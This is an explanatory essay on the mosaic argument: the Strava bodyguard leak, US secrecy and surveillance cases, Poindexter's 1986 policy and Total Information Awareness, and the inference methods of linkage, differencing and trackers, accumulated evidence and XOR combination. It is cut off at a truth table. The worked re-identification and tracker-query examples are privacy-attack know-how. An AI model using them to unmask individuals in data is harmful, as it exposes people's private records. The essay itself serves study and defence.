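# The mosaic argument: whether harmless pieces of data add up to dangerous knowledge

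## What does the mosaic argument claim?

The mosaic argument is the claim that facts which are harmless one by one can yield harmful knowledge when someone combines them. It also goes by the names mosaic theory, mosaic effect and, where the harmful result is a person's identity, jigsaw identification. The idea comes from intelligence analysis. Lawyers, officials and privacy advocates have since carried it into disputes over government secrecy, police surveillance, the detention of terrorism suspects and the publication of official data. (Stock-market analysts use "mosaic theory" for a way of valuing companies from scraps of information, which is a separate subject.)

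A Swedish case from 2025 is a simple example of the mechanism. Bodyguards who protect the country's politicians had posted their runs and bicycle rides on Strava, an app for sharing workouts. A jogger's route through a Norwegian town reveals little on its own, but it shows where the prime minister is to a reader who knows that the jogger is travelling with him. The newspaper Dagens Nyheter tracked more than 1,400 workouts by seven bodyguards. *Swedish PM's movements leaked by bodyguards uploading workouts on Strava* (Guilbert, 2025) reports that on at least 35 occasions the posts revealed the location of Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, including hotels and his private residences. After the story ran, the profiles went private or disappeared.

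Aggregation is gathering many items into one collection, whether or not anyone infers something new from them. The newspaper aggregated when it collected the 1,400 workouts. Inference is deriving a fact that none of the collected items states. No workout stated where Kristersson was sleeping, so a reader has to work that out from who ran, where and on which date. The marginal piece is the single item in dispute, and its weight is how much it adds to everything already available. One bodyguard posted a run in Bodø, Norway, while Kristersson was meeting the Norwegian and Finnish leaders there. That workout adds little for anyone who already knows about the meeting, whereas a workout on Åland, an autonomous region of Finland, adds a great deal when it is posted during a private family holiday.

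The US government's official definition of the mosaic effect appears in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget on how federal agencies should publish their data. The memorandum defines the effect as the risk that a set of data will compromise "a protected interest", such as privacy, national security or law enforcement, when combined with other available information. Before agencies release anything potentially sensitive, they must consider other public data in any medium and from any source. Congress had already written the privacy part into law. The provision, which appears in PocketLaw's *Section 3511 data inventory and federal data catalogue*, covers data that pose no privacy risk "in isolation" but may do so when combined with other information. The memorandum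 dates from the last days of the Biden administration and remains in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*.

### From a description to a policy

Jameel Jaffer, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, drew the distinction that most of the dispute depends on. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) called the mosaic idea uncontroversial as a fact about the world but controversial when used to support a policy, which he said is how people usually use it.

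The example of the Swedish bodyguards shows that some harmless facts combine into a harmful one, and nobody seriously denies it. But that barely helps a judge decide whether an agency may withhold a particular flight log. The judge needs to know whether that log, together with whatever an adversary already has, would disclose something that matters. David Pozen, who wrote the first detailed study of the subject as a law student in 2005, took much the same view. In his abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he accepted the theory as "essentially valid" but objected to the unfalsifiable ways in which agencies had applied it.

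People have drawn at least four policies from the premise, and they do not sit comfortably together.

The most familiar use of the argument is to withhold records. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions, but an agency can concede that a record is harmless on its own and still withhold it because it might complete a larger picture. The reasoning is that American analysts can work out the plans of potential adversaries without relying on spies and satellites and, as the presenter of WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* put it, "if we can do it, so can they." Jaffer also describes a related use, in which the government invokes the premise to silence citizens who would otherwise have a right to speak. The premise also supports the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit on national security grounds.

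The premise that supports withholding data also supports collecting it. If a record's meaning depends on other records, nobody can tell when it arrives whether it will matter, so the safe course is to keep everything. This is the reasoning behind bulk collection, which means acquiring records about many people without suspecting each of them. Admiral John Poindexter argued for both, for withholding in 1986 and for collecting in 2002.

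A third use is to prove a case. *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (Pallitto, 2013) examines the argument in the habeas petitions of "war on terror" detainees, in which a prisoner asks a court to rule on whether the detention is lawful. The government argued that courts should weigh its evidence as a whole instead of dismissing items one at a time. Pallitto called this use expansive, because it enlarges what the government can establish, and called the state secrets use restrictive, because it shrinks what the public can find out. He thought both threatened civil liberties. The word "harmless" also changes meaning in detention cases. A piece of information in a FOIA dispute is harmless if releasing it alone would hurt nobody, whereas in a detention case it is weak evidence that would not justify holding anyone on its own.

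The last use of the argument is to restrict surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and privacy advocates argue that watching someone for long enough amounts to a search even if no single observation does. The federal appeals court in Washington gave an example in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a case about a satellite tracker on a car. One trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a trip followed a few weeks later by a visit to a baby supply store suggests that she is pregnant (quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, 2014).

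### The same premise on both sides

The court in *Maynard* openly took its idea from national security cases, comparing its reasoning with the mosaic theory that the government often invokes in them. In a passage that emptywheel reproduces, it quoted a Supreme Court decision in favour of CIA secrecy: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view of the scene. The same appeals court had already accepted the argument when the government made it. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the court relied on mosaic grounds to let the Justice Department withhold information about hundreds of people it had detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

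Within seven years, one court used the same premise both to withhold facts about the government's detainees from the public and to keep facts about a driver from the police. Litigation over phone records brought these two uses together in the following decade. The National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, and in *Klayman v. Obama* a federal judge found that such records, once a few "scattered tiles", now made up an entire mosaic of a person's life. *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*, a Just Security essay from the time of the appeals, argues that if the mosaic rationale is right for FOIA, then bulk collection raises privacy concerns that the Fourth Amendment ought to reach. The argument had some force because, according to the conference volume *Democracy and Homeland Security*, the federal government after 2001 expanded its power to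 collect information while limiting what private people could learn about its activities.

A government that relies on the mosaic premise in a secrecy case cannot consistently ridicule it in a privacy case. Likewise, critics who believe that call records add up to a picture of someone's life have to allow that detention records might add up to a picture of an investigation. But neither side has to accept the other's conclusion. A person can consistently favour both secrecy and bulk collection if they think that foreign intelligence services are skilled at assembling data and have bad intentions, while the NSA is also skilled but adequately supervised. Someone else can reverse both judgements. The two sides share the premise but disagree about who is assembling the data, what they already hold and what they would do with the result.

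### Five conditions

Between "some facts combine" and "withhold this record" (or "collect these records") lie several further claims, and anyone who relies on the mosaic argument is committed to all of them:

1. The assembler can obtain the pieces and join them.
2. The pieces are accurate.
3. The assembler can tell which pieces to join.
4. The result is harmful, and the assembler could not get it more directly.
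5. The piece in dispute makes a difference to the result.

For someone who wants to collect records or prove a case, "harmful" in the fourth line should read "worth knowing". The rest stands unchanged.

A case from the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran satisfies some of these much better than others. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four large American bases in Kuwait, Jordan and Qatar for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Google Maps had dozens of labels for buildings inside such bases, including headquarters, living quarters, gyms and fuel points. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, it marked the main headquarters and a gym, and Iranian strikes destroyed both. Reviewers of the gym had indicated when it was busiest.

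Obtaining and joining these pieces took no special access. Every label, review and photograph was public and referred to a place, so their locations were enough to connect them. The Swedish workouts were connected by the runner's name instead. Companies already sell this kind of joining as a service. According to Lawfare, which cites the Washington Post, a Chinese firm called MizarVision uses AI on Western and Chinese data to catalogue activity at US bases in the Middle East.

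Checking accuracy took more effort. A label on an online map may be old, mistaken or a joke, and a planner who trusts a wrong one aims at the wrong building. Vandermeersch checked the headquarters label against a photograph, published by the US military, of soldiers posing in front of the building. He matched the flagpoles and the layout to the satellite picture. The photograph was harmless public relations, but it confirmed a label that had only been plausible. Mosaics often grow this way, with a new piece of data that may reveal nothing new but still raises confidence in an older piece.

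The case is weaker than it looks on the question of how someone would know which pieces to join. Bellingcat chose bases that Iran had already hit and compared the labels with buildings that were already rubble. An investigator who starts from the damage can see at once which of several dozen labels mattered, but a planner had to choose among all of them before the strike. That choice is easy when a building is marked "Main HQ", so the objection weakens this example only a little, but it applies to nearly every mosaic that someone reconstructs after the event. Dagens Nyheter, likewise, had to know which seven accounts to follow among the millions on Strava.

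An adversary may also have a more direct route to the same knowledge. Knowing where soldiers gather plainly helps an attacker with missiles. Yet the bases were not secret, and Iran reportedly had Russian intelligence, including satellite imagery. The experts Vandermeersch consulted thought the map data could have helped Iranian targeting, but cautioned that Iran had other sources. Nobody has shown that any strike depended on Google Maps. An adversary with satellite photographs of a base may not need reviews of its gym, or may need them only to learn what the photographs leave out, such as when the gym fills up.

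That leaves the difference made by one piece, which is usually the only thing a court or an agency has to decide. It can be put as a small formula. Let *K* stand for everything the assembler already has, *x* for the piece in dispute and *H* for the harmful conclusion. The weight of the piece is then

P(*H* | *K* and *x*) − P(*H* | *K*),

the assembler's justified confidence in the conclusion with the piece, minus the same confidence without it. The difference is close to zero when *K* already settles the matter. It is also close to zero when *K* is so thin that the extra piece leads nowhere. Governments can ask Google to blur or remove sensitive material, and removing the headquarters label at Camp Buehring today would achieve very little, because the building's location has since appeared in the press.

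Under the formula, releases that each look harmless can together give away a secret. Suppose an agency releases ten tables over several years, and each raises an outsider's confidence in some secret by five percentage points. No single table looks worth withholding, but together they raise that confidence by fifty points. Judging each table as if it revealed the whole secret would prevent this, but it would also justify withholding anything at all. OMB therefore tells agencies that the risk of re-identification (attaching a name to a record from which names had been removed) changes over time, and that they must reassess it before every new release. That is sensible, though it requires an agency to keep track of what everyone else has published. The memorandum also allows releases that carry some mosaic risk. Agencies must weigh the risk against the public interest and cut only the minimum,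 and "in case of doubt, openness should prevail." A mosaic argument that meets all five conditions therefore deserves consideration but does not by itself settle the policy.

The condition that causes the most trouble depends on who assembles the pieces. An agency that withholds a record has to guess what an unknown adversary already holds, so its claim about what the record would add is hard to prove and about as hard to refute. A government that collects records can combine them as it likes, but its analysts may not be able to pick out the important ones from millions. Police who track one car for a month have a much easier task, because their pieces arrive in order and concern a car they have already chosen to watch. In a detention case, the judge has every piece, so the main question is whether the pieces are accurate. Ten doubtful reports can support one another unless they all come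 from the same informant.

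## What did John Poindexter argue in 1986 and in 2002?

John Poindexter, a naval officer with a doctorate in physics, was President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser in 1985 and 1986. In that job he issued a policy on protecting unclassified information from foreign powers, which its supporters defended with the mosaic argument. The White House withdrew the policy after less than five months. Poindexter returned to government in 2002 to run a counter-terrorism research office at the Pentagon, where he proposed technology for searching the records of ordinary life, such as travel bookings and purchases, for traces of terrorist plots. Congress closed the office after about twenty months.

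### The 1986 policy on sensitive information

The sentence that ties Poindexter's policy to the mosaic argument comes from the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), also called National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). Reagan signed it on 17 September 1984, two years before the policy. He was concerned that foreign powers could intercept government communications and break into government computers. He wanted to protect the unclassified material on those systems as well as the secrets, because information that is "unclassified in isolation" can often reveal secrets "when taken in aggregate."

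NSDD-145 put a group of senior officials in charge, chaired by the national security adviser, and gave the NSA director the leading technical role in securing government computers. An NSA official later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center quotes the memo on its *Computer Security Act of 1987* page. Reagan offered private companies only encouragement, advice and, where appropriate, help.

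Foreign powers could also look up information in online databases without intercepting anything. One online network offered abstracts of scientific papers to subscribers around the world, including in Eastern Europe. Physics Today's *In rough waters* (1987) describes a Pentagon paper on this risk from the same month as NSDD-145. Its writers concluded that databases saved Soviet military industries "millions of rubles" and years of research and testing, but they cited no evidence. They recommended screening every proposed entry and either keeping sensitive government information out of public databases or limiting it to American and allied defence contractors.

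On 29 October 1986, as chairman of the group that Reagan had set up, Poindexter issued NTISSP No. 2, *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986). He told federal agencies to protect sensitive but unclassified information in proportion to the harm that its disclosure or loss could cause. The policy defined this as any information whose disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction "could adversely affect national security or other Federal Government interests." Those other interests were broad and included economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and technological information. The head of each agency would decide what qualified.

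That definition depends on harm, and the policy never mentions combining items. (One page is withheld from the CIA's released copy, but the definition and the instructions to agencies are there.) An item could qualify because it was damaging by itself or because it might become damaging when combined with other information, and agency heads did not have to specify which. The word "could" also set no minimum for how much an item had to add to what an adversary already knew. The policy therefore allowed for the mosaic argument without stating it. Its advocates did state it. Physics Today reported their claim that computer searches could piece unclassified data together into a "mosaic" of classified information.

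The database industry learned of the policy on 11 November, when a Pentagon official, Diane Fountaine, spoke at its convention in New York. Physics Today's *Making waves* quotes her as saying that the government had already decided to protect information and that the question was "where will the controls be applied?" Her listeners wanted to know how they could be expected to turn customers away or police their own systems. Jack Simpson, whose company ran the legal and news databases LEXIS and NEXIS, thought the restrictions could hold back American research. Fountaine's superior, Donald Latham, replied that "sensitive" was not a new classification category and only marked information that needed some protection. Another Pentagon official said the policy affected only the department's own databases and communications links.

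Scientific societies, library associations and civil liberties groups joined the companies in opposing the policy. Few of the critics disputed that the government should protect vital information. They argued that restricting unclassified information would hurt the United States more than its adversaries, an objection to the policy that doesn't challenge the mosaic premise. Critics in Congress worried more about who would decide. Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who led the House inquiry, called the policy an "unprecedented expansion of the military's influence into our society."

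Some of the alarm went beyond what Poindexter had written. Physics Today reported that the policy would have let the NSA and the Defense Department review what went into databases as remote from defence as Medline, an index of medical research. Under the policy's text, however, agency heads make the decisions and the NSA's director assists them when asked. But the policy also applied to contractors and covered "government-derived" information, which could include much of what commercial databases sold. The companies had a more immediate reason to worry. An American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyer testified that CIA and NSA officials had begun visiting database firms to discuss restrictions on information or subscribers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel to Subpoena Poindexter to Explain Curbs on Data*.

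Poindexter never explained to Brooks's committee what he thought the Soviets could assemble. He had resigned in November 1986 over the Iran-Contra affair, in which the administration had secretly sold arms to Iran. He declined an invitation to testify about the policy. The committee then subpoenaed him, and at the hearing on 17 March 1987 he invoked his right against self-incrimination. The same day, Reagan's new chief of staff, Howard Baker, wrote to Brooks that the White House had revoked the policy.

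NSDD-145 remained in force, including its sentence about aggregation, and the NSA kept its leading role, as Agres reported later that year in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data*. Congress addressed that role in the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which made the civilian National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards on federal computer systems. GAO, the congressional audit office, had testified that the bill had much the same purpose as NSDD-145 but gave a civilian agency the final say, except over classified and certain defence-related information. Agres's *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (1988) quoted the Information Industry Association calling the Act "a tremendous step forward." Neither side in the dispute had shown whether Soviet analysts were building mosaics from American databases.

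### Total Information Awareness

Poindexter traced his second project to the shooting of Reagan in 1981, when he was a military assistant at the White House. He set up a crisis-planning group there, and it came to consider whether data analysis might reveal the outlines of future events. CSO's *The Short Life, Public Execution and (Secret) Resurrection of Total Information Awareness* (2004), which draws on an interview and a conference talk, describes how the idea developed after that. The work stalled after Iran-Contra, for which a jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies, including lying to Congress (the convictions were later overturned). It resumed in the late 1990s as a project at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon. Poindexter proposed Total Information Awareness (TIA) in October 2001, a month after the September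 11 attacks, and in January 2002 he became head of DARPA's new Information Awareness Office.

Poindexter (2002) set out the reasoning in *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, a speech to a DARPA conference in Anaheim, California, on 2 August 2002. He began by saying that during the Cold War, intelligence agencies knew their targets, even when the intelligence was hard to get. Now they were looking for thousands of people whose names and whereabouts the government often did not know. He compared the task to finding submarines "in an ocean of noise."

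Poindexter's central claim was that people who plan an attack have to travel, communicate and buy things, and that these transactions leave a "signature" in databases. The government would therefore have to search what he called the transaction space, in addition to its usual sources, and pick out this signal from the noise of everyone else's transactions.

Poindexter saw that having the data would not be enough. In connecting the dots, he said, "one of the problems is to know which dots to connect." Knowing which data to connect is the third condition a mosaic argument has to meet, and he proposed a set of tools to help with it. Some would extract facts from text and speech in many languages, and others would look for links between people and events. A project called Genisys would let analysts treat scattered databases around the world as if they were one.

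Poindexter expected the evidence to always be ambiguous, so analysts with different points of view would use the tools to build competing hypotheses about what was being planned, rather than a single correct picture. Officials would then use those hypotheses to estimate a range of plausible futures and consider what each possible intervention might do. This makes the proposal more careful than the name Total Information Awareness suggests. Poindexter later told CSO that total awareness was a good research goal, though nobody, himself included, believed it was achievable.

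In the last step, DARPA would simulate billions of ordinary transactions, and a "red team" playing terrorists would hide the traces of a plot among them. The office could then test whether its software found the plot, without using anyone's real records. Such a test can show whether software finds the sort of plot a red team imagines, against a background programmers have invented. It can't show that real terrorists leave a distinctive signature, which was the most important claim.

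In O'Harrow's interview *John Poindexter*, Poindexter gave an example of such a signature from the September 11 attacks. He described a group of young foreign men, mainly from the Middle East, who entered the country, took flying lessons, made repeated trips to certain places and arrived at airports in a coordinated way. Most of this is unremarkable for any one person, so the suspicion comes largely from the combination. But Poindexter assembled the pattern after the attacks, when he already knew which men to look at.

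Poindexter argued that people carrying out a plot have to do things that leave records, and that these records form a pattern analysts can learn to recognise. He did not state the general principle that unimportant data, once organised, yield important conclusions, either in the speech or in the article on the subject that he co-wrote in 2006. The nearest statement is the CSO reporter's paraphrase, in which an attack requires preparation and preparation consists of transactions, including "everyday, innocuous ones" such as buying a plane ticket.

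### The adversary and the government as assemblers

In 1986 Poindexter argued for keeping pieces of data away from Soviet analysts, who were thought to be assembling them. In 2002 he wanted American analysts to do the assembling and to have more data to work with.

The difficulty that Poindexter identified in 2002 is also an objection to his earlier policy. If American agencies could not tell which pieces of data to connect, Soviet agencies may not have been able to either. The best reply is that a Soviet engineer would start with a question, such as how American firms make a particular alloy, and could search a database of abstracts for the alloy's name. An analyst looking for unknown terrorists has no name to search for and may not know what the plot involves. On this point, the fear of database searches in the 1980s was more plausible than the hope for TIA, although the Pentagon offered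 no evidence that the searches had produced anything secret.

The 2002 proposal was easier to check, because the government could run its own software, count what it found and investigate the errors. Overestimating the Soviet analysts would have denied researchers and database customers access to information, while overestimating TIA would have put innocent people under suspicion.

### The privacy appliance

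Poindexter expected privacy to be the main objection to TIA, and his answer was the "privacy appliance," a tamper-resistant device that would sit between an analyst and a database. His deputy, Robert Popp, explained in Technology Review's *Total Information Overload* (2003) how it would work. An analyst submits a pattern that might indicate an attack, and the appliance checks whether that analyst has the authority to ask. The first answer contains only statistics or records without names. The analyst refines the pattern until it fits a few people, and then has to persuade a legal authority to release their identities. The appliance also sends a permanent record of every query to an outside overseer.

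Popp and Poindexter published the fullest defence of the whole scheme in a computer security journal in 2006. They denied wanting one giant database. Records would stay with their owners, and analysts would query them there. That would limit the damage from a single theft or leak, but it does little to answer a mosaic objection, since records in a hundred places can reveal as much as records in one if somebody can query them together. Poindexter himself had said that Genisys should make scattered databases behave like a single one.

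Popp and Poindexter wanted to remove names from the records, but they noted that analysts would still need an anonymous identifier to connect the results of one query with those of another. An analyst could use that identifier to gather many facts about one unnamed person, and enough facts may reveal who the person is. A diagram in the article lists "inference checking" among the appliance's functions, which presumably means watching for answers that are harmless separately but revealing together. The article does not explain how this would work.

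They also distinguished two kinds of search. A subject-based query starts with a known suspect and follows links to other people, as police have long done. A pattern-based query starts with a model of a plot and looks for anyone whose transactions fit. They considered the second kind essential for finding people with no known connection to terrorism, and acknowledged that no established legal rules governed it. They answered the objection that such searches would flag far too many innocent people by saying that analysts would work in stages, as submarine hunters do, and could not act on a result until an independent legal authority had found probable cause. These stages might protect people from arrest based on a computer match, but they are not evidence that the search would find any terrorists.

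The experiments reported in the article tested other things. In one, analysts assessed the threat to American cities from Al Qaeda's weapons programmes. With the new tools, half as many analysts produced five reports in the time it would have taken to produce one by hand. In another, software sorted detainees at Guantanamo Bay by their resemblance to known terrorists, and the authors wrote that they found no non-terrorists among those it marked as likely terrorists. They called the evidence anecdotal, and camp officials had decided who counted as a terrorist. Everyone in that test was already a prisoner, so it provides little evidence about searching the records of a whole population.

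The technical dispute rested on a disagreement about what privacy is. Popp and Poindexter used a working definition in which privacy is violated only when someone suffers "some tangible loss," such as unwarranted arrest. On that view, a machine that compiles a picture of a person's life and shows it to nobody does no harm. People who use the mosaic argument against surveillance usually think that compiling the picture is already an intrusion, so no appliance that operates after the records are searchable will fully satisfy them.

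### The critics and the end of the programme

The best-known attack on TIA was itself a mosaic argument. In *You Are a Suspect*, a column in The New York Times, Safire (2002) wrote that the government would take a dossier built from commercial records and add passport applications, bridge tolls, divorce records and neighbours' complaints to the FBI. Most of these records already existed in somebody's files, and Safire objected to what they would amount to when combined.

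His warning that this would happen within weeks was wrong, because TIA was a research programme. Popp told Technology Review that it used only simulated data to study kinds of transactions that the government could not normally see. Its other experiments helped agencies share and analyse intelligence that they already held lawfully. But a Pentagon official told Congress in March 2003 that he expected civilian law enforcement to take over the finished system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. Poindexter also said that the United States was a logical place to apply the technology if it worked.

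Accounts of the experiments also conflict. Poindexter told O'Harrow that the real data were foreign "in all cases." But the Congressional Research Service reported that an Army test site in Virginia had tested TIA tools on data about "U.S. persons" that intelligence agencies could already use lawfully.

Supporters thought the critics were defending the kind of ignorance that had allowed September 11. Taylor, in *Big Brother and Another Overblown Privacy Scare*, drew on a report from the Markle Foundation, which had studied how the government could use information against terrorism. Checking airline passengers against a watch list in August 2001 would have flagged two of the nineteen hijackers. Their addresses could have led to three more, one man's phone records to another five, and a shared frequent-flyer number to an eleventh. This is strong evidence that agencies should have combined the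 available information. But the chain starts with two names the government already had, so it supports subject-based searches. The harder and more controversial part of TIA was meant for cases with no name to start from.

Other critics doubted that the technology would work. Timothy Edgar, a lawyer for the ACLU, told Congress that much of the information in the databases was too unreliable to mine. Scientific American's *Data Fusion* later criticized the comparison with submarines. Every point in the ocean has a latitude, a longitude and a depth, but much of the world's data is unmapped, and one person's name may appear in it under a dozen spellings. Analysts have to establish that transactions belong to the same person before they can see a pattern in them. False alarms also become overwhelming when the people sought are extremely rare.

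In February 2003 Congress ordered a detailed report on TIA and threatened to cut off the programme's funding if the report did not arrive by 20 May. The Pentagon delivered it and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. There had also been confusion about the budget, because the TIA system had $10 million that year while the office's research projects together had $137.5 million. Government Executive's *Privacy advocates turn tide in homeland security debate* (2003) reported that by the summer the House favoured requiring congressional approval before any agency used the technology, while leading senators wanted to stop all the funding.

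A separate scandal further weakened Poindexter's position. His office had been planning a market where people could bet on future events in the Middle East, and a contractor's website had listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a possible bet. Poindexter resigned two weeks after the outcry, though he said he had already planned to leave. In a last appeal in The New York Times on 10 September, *Finding the Face of Terror in Data*, Poindexter (2003) argued that the government already had far more data than people could analyse and needed better tools to search and share it. This was the least disputed part of his case, and it did not depend on access to people's shopping records.

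It did not save the office. Two weeks later Congress passed a defence spending bill under which the Information Awareness Office was to be "terminated immediately," in the words of a New York Times report excerpted by EFF, a digital rights group. But the New York Times' *Congress Shuts Pentagon Unit Over Privacy* (2003) noted that the law still allowed "processing, analysis and collaboration tools" from the office to be used for foreign intelligence. Poindexter told CSO that some of the work had moved into the classified part of the budget, where the public could not follow it. The research on protecting privacy did not move with it, and the laboratory developing the privacy appliance lost its contract.

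## How can harmless facts combine into a harmful one?

Computer scientists had been working since about 1970 on the "inference checking" that Popp and Poindexter wanted for their privacy appliance. Some studied databases meant to publish totals and averages while keeping individual records private, and others studied military databases that hold both secret and unclassified material. They found that a harmful fact can come from matching records, subtracting one total from another, or gathering many weak clues that support the same conclusion. It can even come from combining pieces that individually carry no information.

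### Linkage

Linkage means matching records in different datasets that concern the same person or thing. Suppose a hospital publishes a list of treatments without patients' names but with each patient's birth date, sex and postcode area. A voter register gives the same three details with names. Neither list alone shows what any named person was treated for. Someone with both lists can match the three details, and if only one resident has that combination, they can identify who received the treatment.

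How often only one resident fits depends on how many combinations there are. If residents' ages span 80 years, there are 365 × 80 = 29,200 possible birth dates, and two sexes make 58,400 combinations. Now spread 10,000 residents evenly over them. Any one resident has 9,999 neighbours, each with a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing the same combination. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84,

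so about 84% of residents are unique.

Each detail is vague by itself. In a country of 330 million people, a full birth date fits about 11,000 of them, a postcode area might hold 10,000, and either sex fits about 165 million. Information theory measures how far a detail narrows the search in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Halving 330 million about 28 times leaves one person, so about 28 bits are enough to single out anybody in the country. Sex supplies one bit, and the birth date and postcode area supply about 15 each, for a total of nearly 31. That is slightly more than necessary, which is why most residents are unique but some still share all three details with a neighbour.

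Bits add up like this only when the details are unrelated. In a postcode area of 10,000 students born within the same four years, birth date and sex give only 2,920 combinations, and about 3% of the students have one that no other student shares. Real populations fall somewhere between these cases, and researchers have measured the rates.

Database designers can accidentally restore a link between facts that they had deliberately separated. *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, a workshop volume edited by Burns (1993), contains an example by Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of the research institute SRI International. One table holds employees' names and addresses, another holds salaries, and only a secret third table shows which salary belongs to whom. Then someone adds each employee's start date to the salary table. A start date isn't sensitive, but colleagues can easily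 find out when someone joined, and if nobody else started that day, they can identify that person's salary. Putting the start date in the table of names instead would have avoided the problem.

### Differencing

A company with 41 employees publishes its monthly payroll, $246,000. It hires one person, and the next month's payroll is $252,500. Neither total alone reveals anyone's pay, but both include the same 41 salaries, so subtracting one from the other leaves the new employee's salary, $6,500 a month.

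The subtraction works only if nothing else has changed. If the other 41 had also received a 1% raise, the second total would have been $254,960, and an outsider who didn't know about the raise would have put the new salary at $8,960.

An obvious defence is to refuse questions about very small groups. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at Purdue University, showed with two colleagues how little this achieves. Writing in 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, invented a college of mathematical sciences with twelve people on its books, where Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. The college's database answers questions only about groups of two to ten people. (It has to refuse the larger groups as well, because the total for eleven people, subtracted from the total for all twelve, gives away the twelfth.)

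A snooper who wants Dodd's salary asks for the combined pay of all the women, which is $90,000, and then for the combined pay of the women who are not professors of computer science, which is $75,000. The database answers both questions because the groups, with five and four members, are large enough. The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. Jan Schlörer, a German researcher, had already called a group like the second one a "tracker" because it helps someone track down more about a person they can already describe.

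Denning and her colleagues then found trackers that work on anyone in the database, and the group of seven men is one of them. The snooper asks for the total pay of everyone who is either male or a female professor of computer science, and gets $119,000. The same question with "female" in place of "male" gives $90,000. Together these answers total $209,000 and count everyone once except Dodd, whom they count twice. The men's and women's totals add up to $194,000, so Dodd's salary is the difference, again $15,000. To find somebody else's salary, the snooper keeps the same two groups and replaces the description of Dodd with one of that person.

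In this database, any group of four to eight people can serve as a general tracker. Schlörer calculated that when every trait is equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups qualify, so a snooper can find one by guessing. Under a stricter limit, which allowed answers only about groups of four to eight people, Denning and colleagues could still work out that Dodd had made a political contribution of $50. They also pointed out that a database is more useful to researchers when the people in it vary more, but that this variety makes trackers more likely to exist. They concluded that a database cannot offer exact totals for any group a user chooses and also keep every record secret. Later methods, including differential privacy, give up some exactness.

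Harmless statistics can combine into a harmful fact because each total is made from individual records. Denning and Schlorer write in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that seemingly innocuous statistics "contain small vestiges of the data used to compute them."

A tracker needs a database that answers whatever questions the snooper chooses. A statistical office may publish only a fixed set of tables, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a method for inferring people's attributes from a limited number of fixed totals.

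### Accumulating evidence

Subtraction gives a definite answer, but many mosaics only make a conclusion more likely. Suppose the odds that a hypothesis is true are one to a million, and an analyst finds a clue that is ten times more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The clue multiplies the odds by ten. Further independent clues of the same strength change the odds as follows.

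| Independent clues | Odds that the hypothesis is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Suppose a group contains one guilty person and a million innocent ones. Each clue fits the guilty person and a tenth of the innocent people who remain. After six clues, one innocent person is left, so the analyst has two suspects and no way to choose between them.

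Every clue in the table is equally strong, but some raise the probability far more than others when added to the clues before them. The first raises it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, while the sixth raises it by 41 points. An official could honestly call the first clue negligible when asked to release it, but not the sixth, even if the two documents were equally informative.

Clues from the same source don't multiply in this way. If six newspapers repeat one rumour, the analyst has only one clue, and the odds are 1 to 100,000. Most real clues fall between full independence and repetition. To test whether a second clue is independent, the analyst can ask whether it would still surprise someone who already knew the first if the hypothesis were false.

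Garvey, Lunt and Stickel describe a military version, in which a flight's destination is secret but the aircraft's range, its payload and the airfield it left from are not. Each of these facts rules out some airports. Knowing which airports can handle that type of aircraft rules out more, leaving a short list that includes the true destination.

Very weak clues can have the same effect if there are enough of them. If each clue is only 1% more likely when the hypothesis is true, about 1,390 independent clues will raise the odds from one in a million to even. Genetic data can supply that many clues. In *Data Protection's Composition Problem*, Fluitt, Cohen and colleagues (2019) ask whether somebody could tell that a particular person took part in a study of hundreds when each participant contributed only a trace of DNA to the mixture. Researchers call this a tracing attack, and Dwork, Smith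 and colleagues treat it as one of the main threats to published statistics in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*.

### Pure combination

A simple construction shows that pieces of data can be completely harmless on their own and still combine into a harmful fact. The examples so far don't show this, because each piece in them reveals a little. A payroll total, for instance, limits what any one employee can earn, so a sceptic could call it slightly harmful rather than harmless.

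Toss two fair coins and write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Call the results *A* and *B*. The secret, *S*, is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. There are four equally likely cases:

| *A* | *B* | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

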